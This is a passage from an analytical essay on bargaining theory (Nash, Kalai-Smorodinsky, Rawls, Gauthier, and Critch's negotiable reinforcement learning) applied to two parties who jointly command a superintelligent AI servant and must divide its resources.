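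This also suggests where unequal bargaining weights might come from. If the parties divide something they both value in proportion to their share, and fighting always gives each party a fixed fraction of whatever is at stake, the theory gives the same result as an asymmetric Nash solution whose weights are in the same ratio as the payoffs from fighting.

For commanders of a decisive servant, the disagreement function depends on what the servant is instructed to do about anything the commanders have not settled. The table shows some possibilities for the running example. The last column applies Nash's solution once, with the result of the first dispute as the disagreement point.

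| What the servant does with anything still in dispute | A's share under Esteban and Sákovics's theory | A's share under Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unused | No prediction | 0.667 |
| Tosses a fair coin over who decides | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Draws lots, 80% for A | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| Wastes half and divides the rest equally | 0.500 | 0.519 |

With the fair coin, the steps are the same as in the discrete Raiffa solution. With the 80:20 lottery, A does better than under Nash's solution because the odds favour A again at every step, whereas Nash's solution takes only the first lottery into account and then treats the commanders equally.

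The theory also assumes that the parties respect their partial agreements even if they later fight over the rest. Esteban and Sákovics compare this to countries at war that agree not to bomb civilian targets. The superintelligence can enforce such agreements better than an ordinary enforcer if it keeps following every joint order already given. If it stops following them when the commanders first quarrel, none of their partial agreements is secure, and they cannot begin to bargain step by step.

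Esteban and Sákovics don't need the umpire of Nash's 1953 model, because their fight comes after the talks have failed, when each side does what is then best for it. Their theory largely works for the siblings, since courts and lawyers exist whatever the siblings say to each other. The commanders' charter is harder to write under this theory than under Nash's, because the writer has to specify what the servant does about every possible remaining dispute. The choice of lottery also still determines who gets most of the resources.

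### Putting both commanders on one scale

Relative utilitarianism rescales each commander's utilities so that its worst outcome has the value 0 and its best has the value 1, then picks the outcome with the highest total. Neither commander can gain by doubling all its utilities, because the rescaling cancels this out. In the running example, where both scales already run from 0 to 1, A gets three quarters of the resources and the utilities are (0.75, 0.5).

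Each commander's best and worst outcomes have a large effect on the solution, even if the servant never brings them about. A commander's range is the difference between its best and worst utilities. In the running example, B's utility at the solution is half the ratio of A's range to B's range, capped at 1.

| Outcomes that set the scales | A's range | B's range | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idleness is the worst for both | 1 | 1 | 0.750 |
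| A's worst is −3 and B's is −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A's worst is −1 and B's is −3 | 2 | 4 | 0.938 |
| Idleness is the worst, but a new project is worth 1.25 to A | 1.25 | 1 | 0.609 |

A wide range hurts a commander because each unit of resources covers a smaller part of its scale. If A can suffer much more than B, A gets nothing. The 1.25 project, which raised A's share under Kalai-Smorodinsky, now lowers it. So A would want the servant to look for things that could delight or horrify B, and to find none that could do the same to A. Counting only outcomes on the Pareto frontier would exclude the horrors but not the project.

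A commander who gets nothing under this rule will not sign the order if the fallback gives it something. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* notes that a bargain needs everyone's consent, which is why bargaining theory assumes a status quo and theories of social choice do not. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) restores the need for consent by starting the scale at the disagreement point and considering only outcomes that are at least as good for everyone. A still gets 0.75 if the servant would otherwise stay idle, but gets 0.895 if it would otherwise draw lots with an 80% chance for A, so Peitler's version depends on the fallback just as Nash's does.

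Peitler defends relative utilitarianism on different grounds. He thinks a group should deal with risk as a rational individual does, so it should never strictly prefer a lottery to all of its possible results. Nash's solution breaks this condition when it settles an indivisible choice by a coin toss, because it ranks the toss above both possible outcomes. Peitler proves that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets this condition along with a few standard ones.

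For rival commanders, this is a doubtful advantage. In the planet example without partial settlement, the total is 1 for leaving the planet untouched, for settling it and for every lottery between the two, so the rule doesn't choose among them. If an outcome worth −0.01 to A were also possible, the rule would choose settling the planet for certain. Peitler allows a coin toss to break ties, and he notes that, according to the American Arbitration Association, its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But a company that loses an arbitration has usually agreed to it beforehand, while the losing commander under joint command could still refuse to sign.

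Peitler also designs a game that lets players reach the solution themselves. Each player proposes an outcome and rates how good it would be for every player, from 0 to 1. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest total rating goes forward, and each player in turn either accepts it or takes a payoff equal to the rating stated for that player. If A exaggerates how much B would like an outcome, B takes the payoff and A gets only its disagreement utility. A servant could run the game, and it would discourage false claims about the other side, but its penalty for exaggerating requires a disagreement point.

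*Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) builds a common scale from a random default. Its example is a pair of Roman co-consuls who must choose one policy. Each scores a policy by the chance that the default would leave them worse off than the policy would. If the default is equally likely to give A any share from 0 to 1, an even split scores 0.5 for both commanders, and the shape of B's utility no longer matters. But whoever chooses the default's probabilities also chooses the scale. If the default is equally likely to give A any share below one half, and never more, the commanders score equally when A gets a quarter.

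### What control of the other commander is worth

Stuart Armstrong's Mutual Worth solution, which he describes in *Gains from trade*, also adds scaled utilities, but it is meant to account for power. Each side's utility is scaled to be 0 at a default point, where the two do not cooperate, and 1 if that side gets complete control over the other's decisions.

Armstrong imagines a republic that spans the galaxy meeting a slug that owns perhaps one leaf. If each side's utilities were scaled from its worst outcome to its best, the slug's wishes would count for a sizeable part of the total. Under Mutual Worth they count for almost nothing, because the slug's utilities are divided by a huge number to reflect the galaxy it would gain by controlling the republic, while the republic's are multiplied by a huge number since it would gain only a leaf.

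Under joint command, each commander controls only its own consent, so a commander who also controlled the other's consent would have sole command. If the servant is idle by default, both scales run from 0 to 1, and the solution is (0.75, 0.5), the same as under relative utilitarianism. If each commander controls half of the servant by default, control of B's half would raise A's utility by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, while control of A's half would raise B's by only 0.293. B's utilities therefore count for more, and A's share is 0.271, so A loses almost half of what it had without a deal.

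A commenter on *Gains from trade* gave a starker case, in which both commanders value resources in direct proportion to their share, and A controls 51% of the servant while B controls 49%. Control of the other's part is worth 0.49 to A and 0.51 to B. Each unit of resources therefore counts for slightly more when A gets it, so A gets everything, as B would if B had the 51%. Another commenter added that A should then turn down a gift that helps both of them if it would help B more, because A could lose its small lead and therefore all its resources.

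Armstrong accepted the calculation and replied that any rule that adds up utilities tends to pick one end of a straight frontier. He also offered a version that considers only outcomes at least as good as the default for both sides. He prefers the original because a player who does not yet know whom it will meet should do better with it on average. The running example slightly supports this, since a player equally likely to be in A's or B's position expects 0.625 under Mutual Worth with an idle servant and 0.618 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. But commanders know their positions, and they have only one servant to share, so later bargains with other partners will not make up for a loss.

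Armstrong assumes the default point and leaves open where it comes from. He suggests that a player's zero might instead be what would happen if an "anti-agent", who wants the opposite of what the player wants, made the other side's decisions. Under joint command, the worst an anti-agent in B's place could do to A is refuse to sign, so A's zero would be whatever the servant does without a joint order. If B could give orders alone, the anti-agent would order the worst thing the servant could do to A. The command rule and the servant's fallback instructions would therefore still determine A's zero.

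## Is a bargain fair if it reflects who could threaten whom?

A bargaining solution determines a deal from the commanders' positions, regardless of how they got them. In the running example, if only A can make threats, and it threatens a disaster worth −1 to A and −10 to B, Nash's solution leaves B with 1% of the resources. B might accept the calculation and still complain that the deal is unfair. Philosophers have argued about this kind of complaint since the 1950s.

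### The pianist and the trumpeter

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, imagined two bachelors in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem of ethics. The problem was how the two should share their evenings, given these utilities:

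| What happens in an evening | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 1 | 2 |
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |

If Luke and Matthew take turns playing, they only have to decide how many evenings each gets. If they can't agree, each can spoil the other's playing. Noise is Luke's worst outcome, but Matthew prefers it to silence.

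Braithwaite recommends a schedule that makes both gain equally compared with both playing at once. This requires a common unit of utility, which he finds by assuming that each musician would benefit equally by switching from his safest strategy, the one that guarantees him the most, to the one that most limits what the other can get, while the other keeps to his own safest strategy. One unit of Luke's utility then counts as 1.25 units of Matthew's, and out of every 43 evenings, Luke gets 17 and Matthew 26. Under Nash's 1953 model, both would threaten to play, and Luke would get only one evening in 14.

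Suppes (1958) reviewed *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* and admired the attempt, but pointed out that Braithwaite defended his unit almost entirely with geometry, which might not persuade two quarrelling musicians.

The fallback has a large effect here too. Suppose the landlord forbids all music until the two agree, so that silence is the fallback, much as idleness is for commanders under a joint rule. If we keep the same unit and give both musicians an equal gain over silence, Luke gets 26 evenings and Matthew gets 17, which reverses their earlier shares even though their tastes have not changed.

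### Rawls's objection

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, says that Matthew gets more evenings because he has a threat advantage, meaning that a failure to agree is worse for Luke than for Matthew. Rawls then changes the example so that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Braithwaite's analysis now lets Matthew play as often as he likes. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong, because the analysis lacks a morally acceptable status quo from which to measure the gains.

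Rawls holds that people accept principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. He therefore assumes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". Trial by combat also settles claims, but a just ranking of claims must depend on relevant facts about people, and their power to intimidate others is not one of them.

A commander can have a threat advantage without making any threats. In the planet example, A gets everything if the servant stays idle, so A is in the same position as the drummer. A very patient commander has a similar advantage over an impatient one. Joint command prevents most threats, but it doesn't make the commanders equally able to bear a deadlock. Rawls would object to other advantages too. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage where Rawls adds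 political power, wealth and native endowments to the things that are not a basis for political justice.

Rawls's remedy is the veil of ignorance. He imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it, their abilities, their goals or even their attitude to risk. Commanders behind the veil could not ask for a fallback that suited them. B's risk aversion, which reduces B's share to a third under Nash's solution, would not disadvantage B either.

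Real commanders, though, know who they are. They could jointly order the superintelligence to work out what they would have chosen behind the veil, but any commander who expected to lose by this would refuse. Rawls's standard lets outsiders judge the commanders' bargain, but it gives a commander with a threat advantage no selfish reason to meet it.

### Gauthier's starting point

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tries to provide such a reason. He wants to show that rational people who care only about their own goals would accept moral limits on how they pursue them. For bargaining, his argument has five steps:

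1. Rational bargainers first claim the most they could possibly get, then make concessions until their claims are compatible. They choose the outcome at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.
2. A fair procedure leads to an impartial outcome only if it starts from an impartial position.
3. Neither the result of an unrestrained struggle nor the result of carrying out threats is an impartial position.
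4. The bargainers must therefore start from a position that excludes whatever anyone gained by making others worse off.
5. Rational people have reason to accept this restriction, because cooperation without it tends to be unstable.

Gauthier calls the rule in the first step minimax relative concession. A bargainer's relative concession is the part of its largest possible gain that it gives up:

(claim − outcome) / (claim − starting utility)

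With two bargainers, minimizing the larger concession makes both concessions equal, which gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the running example with an idle servant, each commander claims 1 and gets 0.618, so each concedes 38.2%.

In the third step, Gauthier rejects two earlier views, which he attributes to the economist James Buchanan and to John Harsanyi. In his chapter *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan starts from people with unequal tastes and capacities and considers what rights they might agree on. Harsanyi used the threat point, as Nash did in 1953.

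Gauthier adapts the condition in the fourth step from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people may take things from nature only if they leave enough for others. Gauthier's version, which he calls the proviso, forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. According to the details quoted in *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990), A worsens B's situation if B ends up worse off than B could expect to be if A were absent. Failing to help B does not count as worsening B's situation, and A may worsen it if A must do so to avoid becoming worse off itself.

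In the pie example, A's threat of harm raised its share from 0.5 to 0.75. The proviso removes this threat from the starting position because B would not face the harm if A were absent, so the commanders divide the pie equally.

The proviso is harder to apply to a commander's refusal to sign. If the servant would obey B alone in A's absence, B could then expect to get everything, so A makes B worse off just by withholding consent. But B does the same to A, and each can argue that it is only avoiding a loss of its own. The proviso then gives no definite starting point.

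The answer is clearer if neither commander could have built the servant alone. Without the other, each could expect only what it held in the old world. In the earlier example, these holdings were worth 4% of the servant's resources for A and 1% for B, so A's share under Kalai-Smorodinsky is 0.608. The proviso also applies to how they acquired those holdings. If A had plundered B and each should have held 2.5%, A's share would fall to 0.583. Correcting for the plunder changes A's share only slightly because the servant has made both commanders so much richer.

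Lehning objects that these starting rights do not come from an agreement, which is odd in a theory of morals by agreement. He suggests a first agreement about rights and a second about dividing the gains. For commanders, the first agreement would need its own fallback, which would restart the regress. Lehning also finds it ad hoc that Gauthier's bargainers keep their unequal natural talents but all have the same bargaining skill.

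### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier illustrates the fifth step with a story about a society in which masters force slaves to work. This is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves, so both sides would gain if the slaves served voluntarily. They make a bargain on those terms, and the masters give up their means of coercion. The former slaves then see no reason to go on serving, because they agreed only because of the coercion, which has ended.

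Gauthier argues that people will willingly keep a bargain only if it would still make sense to them without the coercion that preceded it. Masters who want lasting voluntary cooperation should therefore bargain as if they had never had slaves. He thinks cooperation that violates the proviso has to rely on ideology, entrenched historical factors or differences in technology.

But a superintelligence could make a coerced bargain last. Suppose A uses its threat to get 0.75 of the pie. The commanders then jointly order the servant to enforce this division forever and to destroy the weapon A used. Like the former slaves, B no longer faces the threat, but B can't end the bargain by refusing to cooperate. The servant enforces the division whether or not B is willing and will change it only if A agrees, so A doesn't have to pay guards or worry about a revolt.

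A defender of Gauthier could reply that the servant enforces only what B has signed, so the argument should be about whether B would sign. Gauthier thinks it rational to be narrowly compliant, meaning willing to cooperate only on terms that are close to fair. If A knows that B is narrowly compliant, A gains nothing from a threat.

A may do better by not threatening B even if it is not sure that B would refuse the coerced deal. A gets 0.75 if B accepts that deal, −0.1 if B rejects it and A carries out its threat, and 0.5 if A offers an even split without a threat. The even split is better for A if it thinks B is more than about 29% likely to refuse. A reputation for refusing unfair terms could therefore protect B before the servant enforces anything.

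I find this the best reply available to Gauthier, but it doesn't rescue his conclusion.

A could be just as firmly disposed to reject anything below 0.75, and self-interest alone does not favour B's disposition over A's. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) amends the definition of narrow compliance to meet an objection from Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman, but a better definition would not help B if A expected B to give in. Once B gives in, the servant makes the result permanent. The case against a coerced starting point must then be the moral one that A should not have profited from the threat, even though the deal will last.

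### Mutual advantage or impartiality

The philosopher Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), distinguishes two ideas of justice that help explain this disagreement. In justice as mutual advantage, terms are just if self-interested people would accept them given what they could get without a deal. The terms reflect people's bargaining power, and people comply because they benefit. In justice as impartiality, terms are just if people could defend them to everyone without appealing to bargaining power, and people comply because they want to act in a way they can justify.

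If justice is mutual advantage, B has little to complain about when A gets 0.75 of the pie, since both prefer the deal to what would happen without one. If justice is impartiality, A must explain to B why it should get three times as much, without appealing to its weapon. Gauthier wants people to be just because it benefits them, but he also wants justice to include much of what impartiality requires. He can hope for both in the masters' society, because the masters need willing workers. That reason doesn't apply to a commander whose superintelligence does all the work, since the commander needs only the rival's agreement to the deal.

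A theory of what bargainers will do doesn't have to address fairness. Esteban and Sákovics propose a theory in which power in a conflict determines how the parties divide all the gains. They compare their approach to the way economists work out a price from supply and demand without first deciding what price would be just. Their solution could correctly predict what two commanders will sign without showing whether B has been wronged.

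Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018), which applies Nash's bargaining theory to the social contract, allows bargaining power to count but limits its effect. His stabilised Nash solution maximises the product of gains only among divisions that guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living, where resources allow. He argues that people below the minimum have little to lose from conflict, so a peace that leaves them there is unlikely to last.

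Suppose the minimum is a fifth of all resources. With an idle servant, B already gets a third under Nash's solution, so the guarantee changes nothing. If only A can threaten a disaster, the guarantee raises B's share from 1% to 20%. A still gains from its threat, but much less than it would without the guarantee.

However, a minimum based on basic needs would be far below a fifth of what a superintelligence controls. In the old-world example, 1% of the resources was everything B had owned, so B might live comfortably on it. The guarantee would then have no effect, and A could keep the other 99%. A higher minimum would need a different justification, and the commanders would have to bargain over it. Like Gauthier's, Moehler's argument from stability is also weaker here, because a decisive servant can keep the peace even if B has nothing to lose.

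### People who command nothing

Almost everyone in the world would be neither A nor B. These outsiders cannot give the servant orders or veto the commanders' deal. Their utilities do not appear in the Nash product or the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula, so their interests count only if a commander cares about them.

What outsiders receive depends on which commander can threaten the other, even though the outsiders take no part in the threats. Suppose A would give them a tenth of whatever it gets, and B would give them nothing. If the servant would stay idle when the commanders disagree, the outsiders get 6.7% of all resources under Nash's solution. If only A can threaten the other commander with a disaster, they get 9.9%. If only B can, A gets nothing, so the outsiders get nothing either.

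A commander's concern for outsiders can also weaken its position. Suppose a deadlock would leave the servant idle and cut off the outsiders' water, an outcome worth −1 to A that doesn't matter to B. A's share then falls from 0.667 to 0.333 under Nash's solution, and from 0.618 to 0.464 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. B gains this advantage without threatening the outsiders, because A will accept a smaller share to end the deadlock. A commander who cares about outsiders should therefore make sure the servant's standing instructions protect them.

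Gauthier's proviso offers the outsiders little protection. In a passage that Lehning quotes, Gauthier says that people must have acquired their endowments without taking advantage of others, "or, more precisely, of any other co-operator". In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin (2009) calls Gauthier's theory of distributive justice partial because it covers only the gains from joint endeavours. Commanders with a superintelligence need nothing from the outsiders, so the two groups have no joint endeavour.

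Rawls discusses a similar problem with future generations, who can't take part in an agreement today. To include them, he suggests either imagining the parties as heads of families who care about their descendants, or requiring the parties to choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. The first approach makes future people depend on someone's affection, just as outsiders depend on A's. A rule modelled on the second would allow only terms that the commanders would accept if other people had become the commanders instead.

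Some proposals for AI include outsiders in the bargaining calculation. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should approximate the agreement that everyone affected by a decision would reach in a fair negotiation. They hope to avoid domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others. One version of their ideal is the outcome with the largest Nash product, which multiplies together every affected person's gain over a baseline without cooperation.

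Working this out in full would often take too much effort, so an AI system would choose among simpler methods depending on what is at stake. It could simulate the negotiation, consider what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way, or follow a rule that earlier agreements support. In new situations that affect many parties, it might have to bring real people together to negotiate.

Including outsiders in the product would greatly change the commanders' deal. Suppose the outsiders form one group whose utility equals its share of the resources, and everyone gets 0 if the servant stays idle. The product is then largest when A gets 40%, B 20% and the outsiders 40%. If 100 outsiders are each counted separately, the two commanders together keep less than 1.5%, and with billions of outsiders they would keep almost nothing.

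The baseline also matters in a simulated negotiation. Suppose an idle servant would leave the group of outsiders to starve. Starving is worth −1 to them, and having enough food but none of the servant's resources is worth 0. The agreement with the largest product of gains then gives them only the food, and the commanders divide all the resources, two thirds to A and one third to B. Levine and colleagues require the agreement to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. That should rule out a baseline created to frighten the outsiders, but it is less clear that it rules out one caused by an engineer's oversight.

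Commanders who care only about themselves would never order the servant to use this method, since each would get more by dividing the resources with the other. The developers would therefore have to build it in before anyone took command. The servant would then not be fully obedient, because it would have to refuse any joint order that the simulated agreement ruled out.

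## Does one bargain settle everything, or must the commanders bargain over each order?

So far, each bargain has ended in a single division of resources. But a servant that works for centuries needs a policy, which specifies what to do in every situation it might meet, given everything it has observed by then. The commanders could bargain once over the whole policy, or over each order when the need arises.

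### A settlement as a pair of weights

Lotteries make the feasible set convex, so at any point on the Pareto frontier we can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives two weights, and no feasible outcome has a larger value of

w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B

than the point where the line touches. Every efficient policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the commanders' expected utilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, uses this fact to study a machine that two parties own together.

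If the commanders have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed whatever the servant observes. This is a version of John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains it for an AI system that serves many people. If everyone's preferences are consistent enough to be represented by utilities, and the system must prefer whatever they all prefer, then it must maximise a sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

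A bargaining solution is then a way of choosing the weights. These priority weights multiply utilities, whereas the bargaining weights in earlier sections are exponents in Nash's product. The table shows the priority weights behind some earlier settlements in the running example.

| Fallback and solution | A's share | A's priority weight | B's priority weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle servant, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.447 | 0.553 |
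| Idle servant, Nash | 0.667 | 0.464 | 0.536 |
| Lottery with 80% for A, Nash | 0.889 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Lottery with 20% for A, Nash | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.629 |

Under Nash's solution, each commander's weight is inversely proportional to its gain over the disagreement point. If disagreement leaves the servant idle, A gains 0.667 and B gains 0.577, so A's and B's weights are in the ratio 0.577 to 0.667. Doubling all of B's utilities would halve B's weight relative to A's and leave the policy unchanged, so B's larger weight does not mean that the servant favours B.

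Small changes in the weights can greatly change how the resources are split. A gets three quarters of them if the weights are equal, and nothing if its weight is a third or less. A policy with such a low weight for A is still efficient, but A would reject it if the fallback gave A anything. Critch lists this as one limit of his result, which describes the efficient policies without considering what each party would get if it refused to cooperate.

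Where the frontier is straight, as in the planet example, weights don't identify a single outcome, so the commanders would have to write the odds of a lottery into the policy as well. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities very slightly to make the frontier curved.

### Commanders who expect different things

Commanders often disagree about facts as well as aims. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

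If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an equal split.

A robot that applies fixed weights after looking at the cake cannot give both owners an expected 27. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot would give it all to Bob if Alice's weight were below one third, cut it in half if her weight were between one third and two thirds, and give it all to Alice if her weight were above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, it could choose between two of these options, but one owner would still expect at most 20.

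To see what an efficient policy does instead, write out the weighted sum before anyone has seen the cake. Each owner's expected utility adds up its utility after each possible observation, multiplied by the probability that this owner gives the observation. The part of the sum that concerns a particular observation is

w_A × P_A(observation) × u_A + w_B × P_B(observation) × u_B

The machine can choose its action separately for each observation, so it should make each of these parts as large as possible. This amounts to multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the machine observed. The machine also has to judge later prospects by each owner's own beliefs, updated on the same observations.

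Suppose two commanders, A and B, start with equal weights, and A gives an event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.1. If the event happens, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If A is Alice and the event is that the cake is red, giving her the whole cake is worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while cutting it in half is worth 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.

In the running example, if the event happens, the weights are 9 to 1 and A gets 99.7% of the resources. If it does not happen, the weights are 1 to 9 and B gets everything. Beforehand, A expects a utility of 0.897 and B expects 0.906, compared with 0.667 and 0.577 under Nash's solution without a bet. Applying Nash's solution to the larger set of policies that includes bets gives almost exactly this policy.

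Small disagreements can have the same effect if they last. Suppose A gives each of a long series of independent events a probability of 60%, and B gives each 50%. If 60 of the first 100 events happen, weights that started equal shift to about 7.5 to 1 in A's favour. If 600 of the first 1,000 happen, the ratio exceeds 500 million to 1, and B has lost nearly all its weight because of an error of ten percentage points.

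B can protect itself by being less certain. If B gives at least a 10% chance to A's whole view of these events being right, B's probability for any series of observations is at least a tenth of A's. Weights that start equal can then never shift further than 10 to 1 against B. A commander about to accept a permanent policy therefore has good reason to take the other side's forecasts seriously.

Different discount rates also shift the weights, but predictably. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers an AI agent that acts for several people and adds up their payoffs, each discounted at that person's own rate. If A and B start with equal weights, and A discounts at 1% a year and B at 3%, A's weight is about seven times B's after a century. B gets more of what it wants early on, and A gets more later.

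### An agent that settles a bet

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, turn the theorem into a method for building an agent. They combine the two owners' views into a single imaginary problem, in which a hidden coin toss decides which owner is right about the world, and only that owner's goal counts. The probabilities of the toss are the starting weights. An agent that solves this problem by ordinary planning will shift its priorities as the theorem requires, because as it learns which world it is in, it also learns whose goal counts.

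They tested the method in FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which an agent moves across a grid. The first owner wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach another goal and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers computed a policy using 331 combinations of beliefs, then ran it both with and without slipping.

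In the world without slipping, the agent started towards the second owner's goal. By the ninth frame, after eight successful moves in a row, it had turned towards the first owner's goal. The second owner had given such a run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the first owner's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for the second owner's goal.

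Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing owner would judge its prospects, since an owner who expects little may want to end the cooperation. From each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations of what the loser believed would happen next. In the world without slipping, the second owner's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Until the turn, that owner still expected a slip, which would have settled the bet in its favour. In the slippery world, the first owner lost hope after one move.

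This confirms that the method behaves as the theorem predicts in one small grid, but it does not test whether real owners would accept the result. One reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that they would, because people often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The reviewer also thought that people might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

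Owners can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs, although another reviewer hoped they would be honest because a model that predicts well earns more weight. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake will be red. If it is red, her weight is still five times Bob's and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is now more than half of Bob's, so the robot cuts the cake in half. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she is honest. By his own beliefs, Bob expects only 18.

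Critch recognises this problem and leaves it for later work. He also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B has seen evidence that A has not, A might offer B some of A's weight in return for the evidence.

### Is a bet a real gain?

Both commanders expect to gain from the bet, but they cannot both be right about its odds. Mongin (2017, written in 1997) calls such cases spurious unanimity. People with different tastes and beliefs can favour the same option because their disagreements cancel out. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs, and they require it to follow unanimous preferences only when everybody shares the beliefs involved.

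Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for separating bets from other trades. An option counts as better for everyone only if everyone prefers it and there is some single set of beliefs under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails because Alice would prefer it to half a cake only if the chance of a red cake were above two thirds, and Bob only if that chance were below one third.

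*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that a version of the unanimity principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes even when everybody considers the same set of probabilities reasonable.

These objections may persuade a developer who writes the superintelligence's instructions on behalf of society, but they give the commanders little reason to refuse a bet that each expects to win. Even if the commanders plan to ask the superintelligence who is right, each would rather sign the bet first and let the answer settle it.

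### When the loser wants new talks

Suppose the event has happened and the policy now gives B 0.3% of the resources. B might accept this as bad luck, since it had given the event a 10% chance. But B no longer gains anything from the bet, and new talks could hardly make it worse off. Critch and Russell think contracts with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still uphold them once the bets are settled.

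Whether B can escape depends on the disagreement point at that moment, which may differ from the one at the original bargain. If the servant keeps following the first settlement until both commanders change it, that settlement is the new fallback, and A can block any change. If either commander can suspend the settlement by asking for new talks, the servant's original fallback applies again. In the table, the commanders use Nash's solution in any new talks.

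| What the servant does if the loser demands new talks | Disagreement point after A wins the bet | A's final share | Utilities that A and B expect before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps following the settlement | 0.997, 0.056 | 0.997 | 0.897, 0.906 |
| Stays idle | 0, 0 | 0.667 | 0.667, 0.577 |
| Tosses a fair coin for command | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.631, 0.608 |

If the loser can always bring back the old fallback, the bet is worthless, because both commanders know that whoever loses will cancel it. In this example, a right to new talks lowers A's expected utility by about 0.23 and B's by about 0.33, even though it seems to protect them both.

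A servant that can never change its policy can't correct it if one commander lied about its beliefs or both overlooked something important. A commander who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens would also lose all its weight forever, like the first owner in FrozenLake.

Letting the commanders change the policy by joint order avoids part of this. The bet remains safe because the winner can refuse any change. The permission also does no harm if the original policy was efficient. If both commanders would welcome a change after an event they both thought possible, planning for that change would have been an improvement at the start, so they would already have included it. The permission matters when their first bargain left something out. However, one commander could use a threat to make the other sign, as with the repeal of the ROSE value.

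A fixed expiry date is riskier than it seems. If the settlement lapses after 20 years and the commanders discount the future at 2% a year, about two thirds of the present value of a steady stream of benefits comes after the lapse, so they can bet over only the remaining third. The commander who prefers the original fallback also has a reason to stall as the date approaches.

The commanders could instead limit how much either can lose. If the policy guarantees each at least a tenth of the resources, A expects 0.82 from the bet and B expects 0.885. They keep most of the gain, and the loser has more to lose by sabotaging the servant. The guarantee would also protect both commanders from mistakes in the beliefs they gave the servant.

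### One order at a time

Bargaining separately over each order means the commanders don't have to foresee everything, but it can waste a lot. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this problem for moral theories that bargain inside one person. In their example, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving a million dollars to local homeless people and spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The table shows the value of each combination under the two theories, utilitarian first.

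| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one, and the common-sense theory strongly opposes it. The utilitarian theory strongly favours reducing extinction risk, and the common-sense theory slightly prefers helping homeless people. If Jenny treats these as two separate bargains, Nash's solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives both theories an average utility of 0. If she treats them as one bargain, with each theory's lowest utility on the frontier as the disagreement point, she lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk, which gives both theories a utility of 9.

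Commanders can bargain over one decision, called a "small world", or over many decisions together, a "grander" one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the grandest possible description the most fundamental, but nobody can use it in practice. They therefore think a good theory should give consistent answers when people divide their decisions into smaller problems, and Nash's solution does not.

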